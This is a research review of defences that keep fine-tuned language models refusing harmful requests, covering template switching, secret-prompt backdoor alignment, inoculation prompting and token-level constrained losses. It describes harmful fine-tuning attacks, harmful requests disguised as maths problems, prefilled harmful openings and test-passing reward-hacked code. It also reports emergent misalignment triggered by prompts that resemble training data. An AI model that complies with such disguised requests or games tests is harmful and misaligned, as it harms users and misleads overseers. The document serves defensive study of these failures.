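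The effect also appears with wording other than Meta's. Lyu and colleagues tested Self-Reminder, a template that puts a safety instruction both before and after the user's text. When they used it in both training and testing, ASR was 21.5%. When they trained with the plain template and added Self-Reminder only at test time, ASR was 0.17% and accuracy was 31.26%, the best result in the experiment.

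Stopping training early is a simpler way to limit damage, but it worked less well. With the same template in both phases, accuracy and ASR generally rose together over the six epochs, so stopping early preserved some refusals but left accuracy lower. Under PTST, ASR stayed low throughout. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from a larger mathematics dataset.

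### Other models, other data and stronger attacks

The next table gives ASR on DirectHarm4 for the other combinations of model and dataset that Lyu and colleagues tried. OpenOrca contains general questions with reasoned answers, and ChatDoctor contains conversations between patients and doctors.

| Model and training data | Safety prompt, no fine-tuning | Plain in both phases | Safety prompt in both phases | PTST |
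|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 36.25% | 21.50% | 2.50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 3.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 22.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, GSM8K | 4.50% | 77.25% | 48.00% | 19.00% |

On OpenOrca, PTST did not reduce accuracy. The model answered 66.0% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 65.7% with the plain template in both phases and 53.0% with the safety prompt in both. This was a single run on 600,000 examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy was slightly lower with PTST, at 72.4% compared with 73.1% with the safety prompt in both phases, but the model had scored 71.1% before any fine-tuning and had little to gain from this data.

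PTST is weaker on Mistral. Even before fine-tuning, Mistral complied with half of the DirectHarm4 requests when it had no safety prompt, so it relied mostly on the safety prompt to refuse. PTST can probably keep a model only as safe as the safety prompt made it before fine-tuning.

PTST is also weaker against deliberate attacks on the model in use. Lyu and colleagues tested harmful requests with nonsensical endings that an automated search had optimised to make Llama-2-7B-Chat comply. The attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time on the model fine-tuned and tested with the plain template, 15% of the time under PTST, and only 2% of the time on the aligned model with the safety prompt.

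The safety prompt also lowered the aligned Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 20.3% to 6.5%. Meta dropped the prompt from its default code in a 2023 update, giving up some safety for helpfulness. Lyu and colleagues measured helpfulness with task scores, which can miss over-refusal.

### Harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems

A provider that already mixes in safety examples barely needs PTST as well for familiar requests. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection to GSM8K, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 fell to between 0.25% and 2.5%, even with the same template for fine-tuning and testing.

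Those safety examples are short, direct requests, much like those in DirectHarm4. To test a less familiar kind of request, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 write GSM-Danger, 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. In one, a man works out how much beer to buy for a party, then asks for help writing a post inviting his friends to a drunk-driving competition. The aligned model complied with at most 4% of these prompts. The table shows ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K and the safety examples together.

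| Template in training | Plain in use | Alpaca in use | Safety prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14% | 28% | 4% |
| Alpaca | 12% | 13% | 1% |
| Safety prompt | 10% | 6% | 12% |

When training and testing used the same template, 12% to 14% of the disguised requests still succeeded. PTST lowered this to 4% after training with a plain template and 1% after training with the Alpaca template. Without any safety examples, the PTST figures were 5% and 1%, so nearly all of the reduction on these requests came from changing the template. Other template mismatches were far less reliable, with 6% to 28% of the requests succeeding.

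The figures come from one training run and 100 prompts that all ask for the same kind of social media post. The difference between 4% and 5% is therefore too small to be meaningful, and even the difference between 14% and 4% is only ten prompts. Safety examples rewritten as mathematics problems, as in Eiras and colleagues, might also have closed the gap. But a provider would have to anticipate that harmful requests would be disguised this way, whereas PTST doesn't require knowing what they will look like.

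### Backdoor Enhanced Alignment

PTST relies on refusals the aligned model already has, and Lyu and colleagues tested it mainly on harmless data. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the template to defend against harmful fine-tuning, by training the model to associate a secret prompt with refusal.

They took the idea from backdoor attacks. In such an attack, someone slips a few examples with an unusual trigger into a training set, and the model then misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. A very small number of examples can be enough, because the trigger is such a clear signal. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment uses the same effect to make a model refuse:

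1. The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens, which customers never see.
2. It puts the secret prompt at the start of the system prompt in 11 safety examples, and leaves the customer's examples as they are.
3. It fine-tunes the model on both sets together with the ordinary loss.
4. Once the model is in use, the provider adds the secret prompt to every request, whether or not the request is harmful.

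A model can fit this training set by complying with harmful requests when the secret prompt is absent and refusing them when it is present. The customer's harmful examples make the difference between these two cases clearer.

Wang and colleagues tested the method against fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. They counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
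|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| The same, with 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| The same, with 11 safety examples that carry the secret prompt | 3.64% | 14.91% |

GPT-4's ratings of the responses support the results of the phrase search. On a scale from 1 to 5, the defended Llama model averaged 1.22 and the original 1.11.

Two checks show that the protection comes from the association learned in training. When Wang and colleagues left out the secret prompt at inference, the defended Llama model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 3.64% to 26.18%. When they added the secret prompt's random tokens to requests for a model that had trained on ordinary safety examples without them, ASR was almost unchanged at 33.09%.

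The defence also worked reasonably well when only a minority of the examples were harmful. With 1,000 dialogues to summarise and 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 72% without a defence, 22.55% with ordinary safety examples and 10.55% with the secret prompt. On a task of writing database queries, the rates were 55.64%, 14.55% and 6.91%. Scores on the two tasks fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46 and from 0.95 to 0.91.

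The method takes little compute to train, but it makes every request 150 tokens longer. Shorter secret prompts gave less protection, and longer ones gave little more. Protection also depended on the choice of safety examples. The main results used one for each of the 11 categories of harm in the test, which favours the defence. ASR was 7.64% with 11 randomly selected examples and 20.73% with examples written by a language model.

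The defended models did not learn to refuse everything when they saw the secret prompt, even though every training example with that prompt ended in a refusal. They did about as well as the undefended fine-tuned models on general tests of knowledge and conversation, although such tests can miss moderate over-refusal.

### Explanations for the effect

Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism behind PTST is not yet well understood, but they suggest that the model can combine what it learned under one template with the safety constraints it associates with another. This describes the result more than it explains it, but the experiments make it possible to compare some narrower explanations.

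One explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model more compliant mainly when the training template is used. This would explain why using the same template for training and testing did the most harm in every column of the GSM8K grid for Llama. It would also explain why the secret prompt works so well, since the model learns opposite responses for two contexts.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this explanation less well. When it was tested with the plain template, ASR was 22.75% after training with that same template, 30.5% after training with the Alpaca template and 36.25% after training with the safety prompt, so matching the templates did the least harm. Also, if everything the model learned were tied to the training template, mathematical accuracy under PTST should have collapsed along with ASR, but the skill mostly carried over.

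Another possibility is that fine-tuning with a safety prompt teaches the model to ignore such instructions. Every question in GSM8K is harmless and every response complies, so a model trained on this data with the safety prompt sees that prompt thousands of times with nothing to refuse. This would explain why switching to a different safety prompt did not fully solve the problem. When tested with Self-Reminder, the Llama model had an ASR of 6.92% after training with Meta's safety prompt, compared with 0.17% after plain training.

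The experiments with the secret prompt support this too. In one variant, Wang and colleagues replaced the random tokens with Meta's safety prompt, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples was only 7.64%. The model had also seen the safety prompt during training, but only paired with refusals. The responses paired with a prompt during training seem to matter more than whether the model has seen the prompt before.

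These two explanations are compatible, and both probably contribute. Neither predicts how large the effect will be for a new model or template.

More recent models show a similar effect, with a clearer drawback. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small aligned models on the harmless Dolly instructions, either with the models' usual chat markers or as raw text, and always tested them with the markers. The table shows their results for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests, and the last column measures how much the model's answers to ordinary instructions overlap with reference answers.

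| Model | Training | ASR, SORRY-Bench | ASR, HarmBench | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| | Raw text | 27.1% | 12.2% | 24.3 |
| | Chat markers | 28.7% | 22.5% | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | None | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| | Raw text | 28.7% | 20.4% | 23.7 |
| | Chat markers | 53.2% | 13.3% | 30.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
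| | Raw text | 35.2% | 17.8% | 23.9 |
| | Chat markers | 41.7% | 31.9% | 29.2 |

Training on raw text preserved refusals better in five of the six comparisons, the exception being Gemma on HarmBench. But the models trained on raw text also improved much less on the task. Qwen's overlap score, for example, rose by only 1.4 points instead of 6.7. Raw-text training may have preserved refusals partly because it had less effect of any kind once the chat markers were back.

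Budathoki and colleagues also measured the refusal direction, which is the direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In models they had trained partly to imitate a larger model's token probabilities, training with chat markers moved this direction further from its original position than training on raw text did. This shows that the template affects more than surface wording, but it does not explain why.

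### Inoculation prompting

Separate work from late 2025 also studies how far what a model learns depends on the prompts used in training. Its central method, inoculation prompting, is to request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leave the request out when the model is used. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on code that passes only the given test and fails on other inputs. When each training prompt explicitly requested such code, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than a model trained on the same code without the request.

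Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model still often wrote in capitals but answered in English.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The gradient on a token's raw score, p − 1, shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The gradient is −0.99 in the first case and −0.1 in the second, so the instruction makes the push toward Spanish about a tenth as strong. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

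Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction at keeping the model from learning to speak Spanish in general. A similar prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

If this were the whole explanation, the effect would depend on what the training prompt means, and a mismatch between the training and test prompts would do nothing by itself. The evidence is mixed. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use the programming language C#, worked much worse than instructions that asked for the bad code. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a meaningless trigger did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad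 behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

However, Riché and Warncke (*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, 2026) repeated experiments from both studies in seven settings and found that irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about honey, often suppressed some of the learned behaviour too. They did not do so in the Spanish experiment, and the results of the coding experiment were inconclusive. The fixed inoculation prompts frequently suppressed wanted behaviour as well as unwanted behaviour. When the researchers replaced a fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings, the wanted behaviour usually returned, but the unwanted behaviour often did too. They conclude that inoculation is real but that part of its apparent effect comes from the mismatch between training and test prompts. Their experiments used one random seed per result.

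A mismatch between the training and test prompts cannot explain all of the protection either. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that training prompts asking for the bad behaviour reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and that some of the protection remained even when the model was used with the same prompt.

This work supports the idea that models tie what they learn to the training prompt, and it suggests why a safety prompt is harmful in training. An instruction to be cautious may act as the reverse of an inoculation by making ready compliance more surprising, so that training has to change the model more to produce it. The safety prompt sharply lowered the aligned Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, which fits this explanation, but the explanation is inferred from separate experiments and neither group tested it.

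Inoculation explains less about why PTST works so well, because the plain template does not ask for harmful compliance and so cannot inoculate the model against it. Inoculation consistently beat PTST in experiments by Wichers and colleagues, but their training data directly demonstrated the unwanted behaviour, often in every example. PTST was designed for harmless data that weaken refusals as a side effect.

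Inoculation prompting is also not yet proven to preserve refusals. When Wichers and colleagues tested some of their models on a standard set of harmful requests, inoculation slightly reduced compliance in two models that had trained on bad code, but increased it in a third, Qwen2.5-7B. The provider must also know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Even when inoculation suppresses a bad response, the model may not give a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained this way rarely corrected a user's false claim.

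### When the training template returns

PTST leaves the damage in the weights. The Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K with the plain template had an ASR of 1.08% when tested with the safety prompt, but 11% with the plain template and 34.08% with a text template that has no turn markers. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment similarly loses most of its benefit when someone runs the model without the secret prompt. Both defences therefore need a provider to add the right template to every request, and they offer little protection once someone else has the weights.

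Even an enforced template covers only the part of the prompt that the provider writes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a prompt resembling the training data can make misaligned answers much more common. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Less than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code.

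The reminder can also come from the user's question. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that included 20% recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they added "in the maritime industry". These experiments measured misaligned answers to innocent questions, not lost refusals. GSM-Danger is the closest equivalent for refusals, since its prompts resemble the training data whatever template surrounds them. PTST left an ASR of 1% to 5% on GSM-Danger, so the safety prompt largely outweighed the reminder.

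It is hard to tell from a prompt's wording alone whether it will bring back the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to an inoculation prompt could do so even when they meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar wording only partly predicts the effect, and that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produces internal activations like those of the training context. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that have this effect by giving the clean training examples many different prompts, including some that contradict the inoculation prompt.

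A provider that relies on changing the template should therefore also test the model with the training template and with harmful requests written in the style of the customer's data. Testing the Llama model with only the safety prompt would have shown an ASR of about 1% and missed the compliance that remained under the other templates.

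## Why constrain the first few tokens of the response?

Changing the template hides much of the damage from fine-tuning but leaves it in the weights. A provider that controls the training loss can try to prevent the damage by penalising changes in the model's token probabilities. A strong penalty on every token would also stop the model from learning the customer's task. In 2024 Qi and colleagues argued that a strong penalty is needed only on the first few tokens of a response, because those are the tokens that alignment mostly changes.

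### Shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. On HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions from their 2023 study, Llama-2-7B-Chat begins 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". As part of their evidence, they put similar openings at the start of unaligned base models' responses to these instructions and let the models write the rest. The table shows how often the completed responses were harmful.

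| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B (base) | Gemma-7B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Given the longest refusal opening, the base models were about as safe as their aligned versions, which gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time without one. Refusals occur in ordinary text, so a base model has already learned how they usually continue. Alignment training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a refusal opening more likely.

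Alignment seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's response. Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer and compared the next-token probabilities of the aligned and base models at every position in that answer. The KL divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes the same pattern, with the aligned model's probabilities returning almost to those of the base model after an early window. Alignment therefore does little to stop a harmful response once it has started. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful response 42.1% of the time.

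"Shallow" describes the model's output better than its internal activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a signal separating harmful from harmless content persists deep into a response and is easy to read at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models keep a refusal signal that no longer triggers refusals.

### Why alignment stays near the start

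Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary alignment training does little to teach a model to refuse after the first few tokens. People who write example responses rarely begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own responses, and once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, training seldom includes responses that begin harmfully.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this mathematically in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. As with safety examples, a token the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to training. After "I cannot fulfill", the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable even for a base model, so most of the gradient comes from the opening.

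Their theorem assumes that, after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above 1 − ε. The sensitivity of the next-token probabilities to changes in the raw scores at those positions is then below √(2ε), which is about 0.14 when ε is 0.01. If the learning rate is also small enough, the aligned model's next-token probabilities at those positions stay close to the base model's.

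Real models meet this condition only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions but levels off at around 0.5. The theorem's upper limit is then about 1, but the strength it limits can never exceed 0.5, so the theorem adds no constraint in this case. The mechanism may still operate in a weaker form.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason why gradients are larger for early tokens. Every later token depends on the early ones, so the parameters that affect the early tokens receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

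### How fine-tuning changes the opening

Harmful fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of a response most. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the fine-tuned model's probabilities also moved furthest from the aligned model's.

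Fine-tuning on a harmful answer pushes hardest on the first token because alignment has made that token unlikely. Suppose the aligned model gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and gives a later token 0.8 because it follows naturally from the text before it. The first token has a loss of 6.9 and a gradient of −0.999 on its raw score, while the later one has a loss of 0.22 and a gradient of −0.2.

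Harmless data can also produce large gradients on the first few tokens when the model gives those tokens a low probability. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat has learned to start its answers to ordinary requests with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the responses in a customer's dataset often begin directly with the answer.

Qi and colleagues measured this on SAMSum, where the task is to summarise chat conversations, and SQL Create Context, where it is to turn questions into database queries. After ten updates, ASR had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% on SAMSum and to 13.6% on SQL Create Context. After more than 600 updates, it was only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%. They suggest that the large early updates to ordinary openings also affect the openings the model uses for refusals. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

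### The constrained loss

Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each response token's probability can move from the aligned model's. For the token y_t at position t of a training response, let Δ_t be the aligned model's log probability minus the current model's:

Δ_t = log p_aligned(y_t) − log p(y_t)

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier response tokens. Δ_t is zero when training begins and becomes negative as the token becomes more likely. The loss proposed by Qi and colleagues is

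L = the sum over t of (2/β_t) × log(1 + exp(β_t Δ_t))

The constant β_t sets the strength of the constraint at position t, and its two extremes show what it does.

When β is small, z is close to zero and log(1 + exp(z)) is approximately log 2 + z/2. The loss on one token is then about (2/β) log 2 + Δ. The first term and the aligned model's log probability inside Δ are constant, so only −log p(y_t), the ordinary fine-tuning loss, depends on the weights being trained.

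When β is large, the loss approaches 2 × max(Δ, 0), which is zero whenever the current model gives the token at least as much probability as the aligned model did. The loss then doesn't push the token's probability higher, but it does penalize letting it fall below the aligned model's. If the data contained every possible token at that position, the loss would be zero only if the current model matched the aligned model's distribution exactly, because one probability cannot rise unless another falls.

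For values in between, the gradient is easier to interpret than the loss. The derivative of the one-token loss with respect to Δ is

w = 2σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The gradient of Δ equals that of the ordinary loss, −log p(y_t), so constrained fine-tuning multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by w. This weight starts at 1, approaches 0 as the token becomes more likely, and approaches 2 if the token becomes less likely than it was initially.

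If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1, Δ is log(0.001/0.1) = −4.61. With β = 0.5, the weight is 2/(1 + exp(2.30)) = 2/11 = 0.18, so the token has less than a fifth of its usual influence on training. The table compares the three strengths that Qi and colleagues used. The last column shows the factor by which a token's probability must rise for its weight to fall to one half.

| Position in the response | β | Weight after a rise from 0.001 to 0.1 | Increase that halves the weight |
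|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.18 | 9 times |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.0002 | 1.7 times |
| Sixth onward | 0.1 | 0.77 | about 59,000 times |

The model can therefore learn the body of a response almost normally, but fine-tuning can hardly make the second to fifth tokens more likely than they were before. The constraint on the first token is looser, so the way a response begins can still change to some extent.

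Qi and colleagues also derive this loss from reinforcement learning. Their objective rewards the model for preferring the customer's responses to the aligned model's own, with a KL penalty of strength β_t at each token position t. Minimising the constrained loss maximises a lower bound on this objective.

The method needs no safety examples, and the provider does not have to identify which of the customer's examples are harmful. The provider does have to compute the aligned model's probability for every response token in the training data, but only once, before training. Any loss of accuracy comes from applying the constraint to harmless examples as well.

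### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, using three harmful datasets and three harmless ones. The identity-shifting data are an enlarged version of the "obedient agent" examples. The backdoor data pair harmful requests with refusals, except when a secret trigger is present. For this dataset, the table gives ASR with the trigger. Both models started with an ASR below 2% on every test.

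| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

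The improvement on harmful data is large for both models. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data barely reduced Gemma's refusals, so the constraint had almost no loss to prevent.

The constraint mostly reduced task performance only slightly. Llama's score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 51.7 without the constraint to 50.1 with it on SAMSum, and from 99.1 to 98.5 on the database queries. The drop was larger on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, where Llama's accuracy was 25.5% before fine-tuning, 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% with the constraint, which therefore removed about a quarter of the gain. Gemma scored 63.6% on GSM8K with the constraint and 63.3% without it.

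### Does the position of the constraint matter?

To check that the early tokens deserve special treatment, Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with the same β at every position.

| Measure | β = 0.1 everywhere | β = 0.5 everywhere | β = 2 everywhere | Stronger on the first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, harmful examples | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| ASR, identity shifting | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
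| ASR, backdoor | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| Overlap score, SAMSum | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% | 37.4% |

A constraint of 0.1 on every token hardly protected the model from the harmful examples. A constraint of 2 on every token was the safest, but accuracy on GSM8K fell far below the 25.5% the model scored before fine-tuning. Constraining mainly the first five tokens was safer than a constraint of 0.5 on every token against all three attacks, and did better on both tasks.

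This is good evidence that early constraints preserve refusals more efficiently. However, the comparison changes the total amount of constraint as well as its position, so a test with a strong constraint on only a few later tokens would have made the evidence more convincing.

In the same table, the weak constraint of 0.1 at every position lowered GSM8K accuracy from 41.7% to 39.4%. Strengthening it on the first five tokens lowered accuracy by another two points, so the stronger constraint on those tokens accounts for only about half of the total loss.

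### The effect of a slower start

When constrained fine-tuning starts, every weight w is 1, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning and could break the refusals before the constraint takes hold. Qi and colleagues therefore used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. They also measured the effect of the warm-up on its own, and these are the ASR figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

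| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Constrained, no warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

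Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety improvement comes from the constraint. This is true only for the harmful datasets, and even there identity shifting needed both the constraint and the warm-up. Among the harmless datasets, the constraint alone did almost nothing on SAMSum, while the warm-up alone reduced the attack success rate to 3.8%. On the database queries, either measure was enough.

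A warm-up does not reduce accuracy. With a warm-up, ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.6% on GSM8K, while constrained fine-tuning scored 37.4%. A provider that is confident its customers' data are harmless should therefore try a warm-up first, and may not need the constraint. So much of the harm on SAMSum came in the first ten updates that the warm-up's smaller steps at that stage would plausibly prevent most of it.

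*LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar result. Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on SAMSum, gave harmful responses to 30.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions with ordinary fine-tuning and 30.3% with the constrained loss. The paper lists its training settings in detail but mentions no warm-up, which probably explains why the constraint failed. On GSM8K, the constraint lowered the rate of harmful responses from 3.3% to 1.2%, but accuracy fell from 42.9% to 35.6%.

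Liu and colleagues protect the first few tokens of the response by changing the data instead of the loss. In one version of their method, they add a note to each training prompt that the answer begins with "Let's solve this problem.", and they put that sentence before the real answer in the training response. The model can predict the sentence by copying it from the prompt, so the first tokens have a low loss and small gradients. Prompts don't include the note once the model is in use.

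This lowered the rate of harmful responses to 3.3% on SAMSum and 0.6% on GSM8K. The SAMSum score fell by only about one point and GSM8K accuracy by about two. The fine-tuned models also stayed closer to the aligned one over the first four tokens of a response, which supports the idea that protecting those tokens preserves refusals. But the training prompts differ from the prompts in use, and the template experiments showed that such a mismatch can protect refusals by itself.

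### Weaker protection in later tests

Constrained fine-tuning looks less effective with newer models and longer training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared it with their own method, which constrains chosen words instead of positions. They trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful, and used Llama Guard 3 as the judge. StrongREJECT is another set of harmful requests, SST-2 is the film-review task, and in AG News the model labels news stories by topic. Each ASR cell gives the figure for ordinary fine-tuning, then for constrained fine-tuning.

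| Model and task | Accuracy: before / ordinary / constrained | ASR, StrongREJECT | ASR, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 56.6% / 81.7% / 56.0% | 71.3% → 10.9% | 94.5% → 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 87.2% / 95.9% / 92.3% | 92.7% → 15.9% | 95.0% → 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 83.2% / 89.9% / 89.3% | 83.7% → 16.9% | 95.0% → 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.4% / 75.6% / 77.6% | 81.5% → 61.3% | 87.0% → 78.5% |
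| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 42.8% / 46.4% / 43.7% | 63.3% → 13.1% | 77.0% → 34.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 73.5% / 75.7% / 78.6% | 89.5% → 26.5% | 86.0% → 42.5% |

The constraint helped in every case, but no model came close to its original safety. Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 78.5% of the HarmBench requests. On GSM8K, the constraint eliminated Qwen's entire gain in accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma scored slightly higher with it than without.

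Longer training may explain part of the difference from 2024. In their harmful runs, Qi and colleagues used 100 examples in batches of 64 for 25 epochs, which is about 50 updates. Wang, Shi and colleagues used 5,000 examples in batches of two for three epochs, which is 7,500 updates. The weight w slows learning on a token without stopping it, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Differences in models, test questions and judges also contribute, and researchers have less reason to tune an older method carefully when they are comparing it with their own.

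Nobody designed these harmful examples to evade the constraint. Qi and colleagues warned that adaptive attacks might defeat their method, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) shows that attackers can build training data that evades defences limited to the first response tokens.

### Very short answers

If the correct answer to a customer's prompt is a single token, such as "positive" for a film review, the constraint covers the entire answer and could prevent the model from learning the task.

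How much the constraint matters depends on the probability the aligned model already assigns to the answer. With β = 0.5, the weight falls to one half when a token's probability has increased ninefold. A label that starts at 0.05 can reach 0.45 by that point, which may well be enough to make it the most likely answer, but an arbitrary code that starts at 0.0001 would reach only 0.0009.

In the tests on Qwen with short labels, the constraint moderately reduced the gain from fine-tuning, by about two-fifths on film reviews and less than a tenth on news topics. These labels are ordinary English words that an aligned model is likely to produce anyway, so a customer with unusual labels could lose more of the gain.

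### Models that reason before they answer

Constraining the first few tokens assumes that they largely determine whether a model refuses. This is less true of models that write out their reasoning first. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two DeepSeek models trained to reason this way, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one on Qwen (7 billion). The vast majority of responses began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. Constraining these tokens would preserve an opening that has little to do with refusal.

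The opening still influences what follows. When Yang and colleagues forced the models to begin their reasoning with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the Qwen-based one. A better opening can make these models safer, but constrained fine-tuning can only preserve the opening the aligned model already has.

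Other work places the important tokens later in the output. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several reasoning models the internal refusal signal drops sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, then its reply. In that model, the KL divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

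The constrained loss can use a large β at any position, so a provider could in principle protect a decision token instead of the opening tokens. But reasoning varies in length, so the provider would have to find that token separately in every response. Customers' training data may also contain no reasoning or decision to constrain.

### Harm that begins later in the response

A safe opening does not guarantee a safe response. In tests by Lyu, Cai and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it continued with harmful content more than 75% of the time when a short harmful passage appeared partway through a refusal. The models' tendency to continue in the same direction as the preceding text sustains harmful content as well as refusals.

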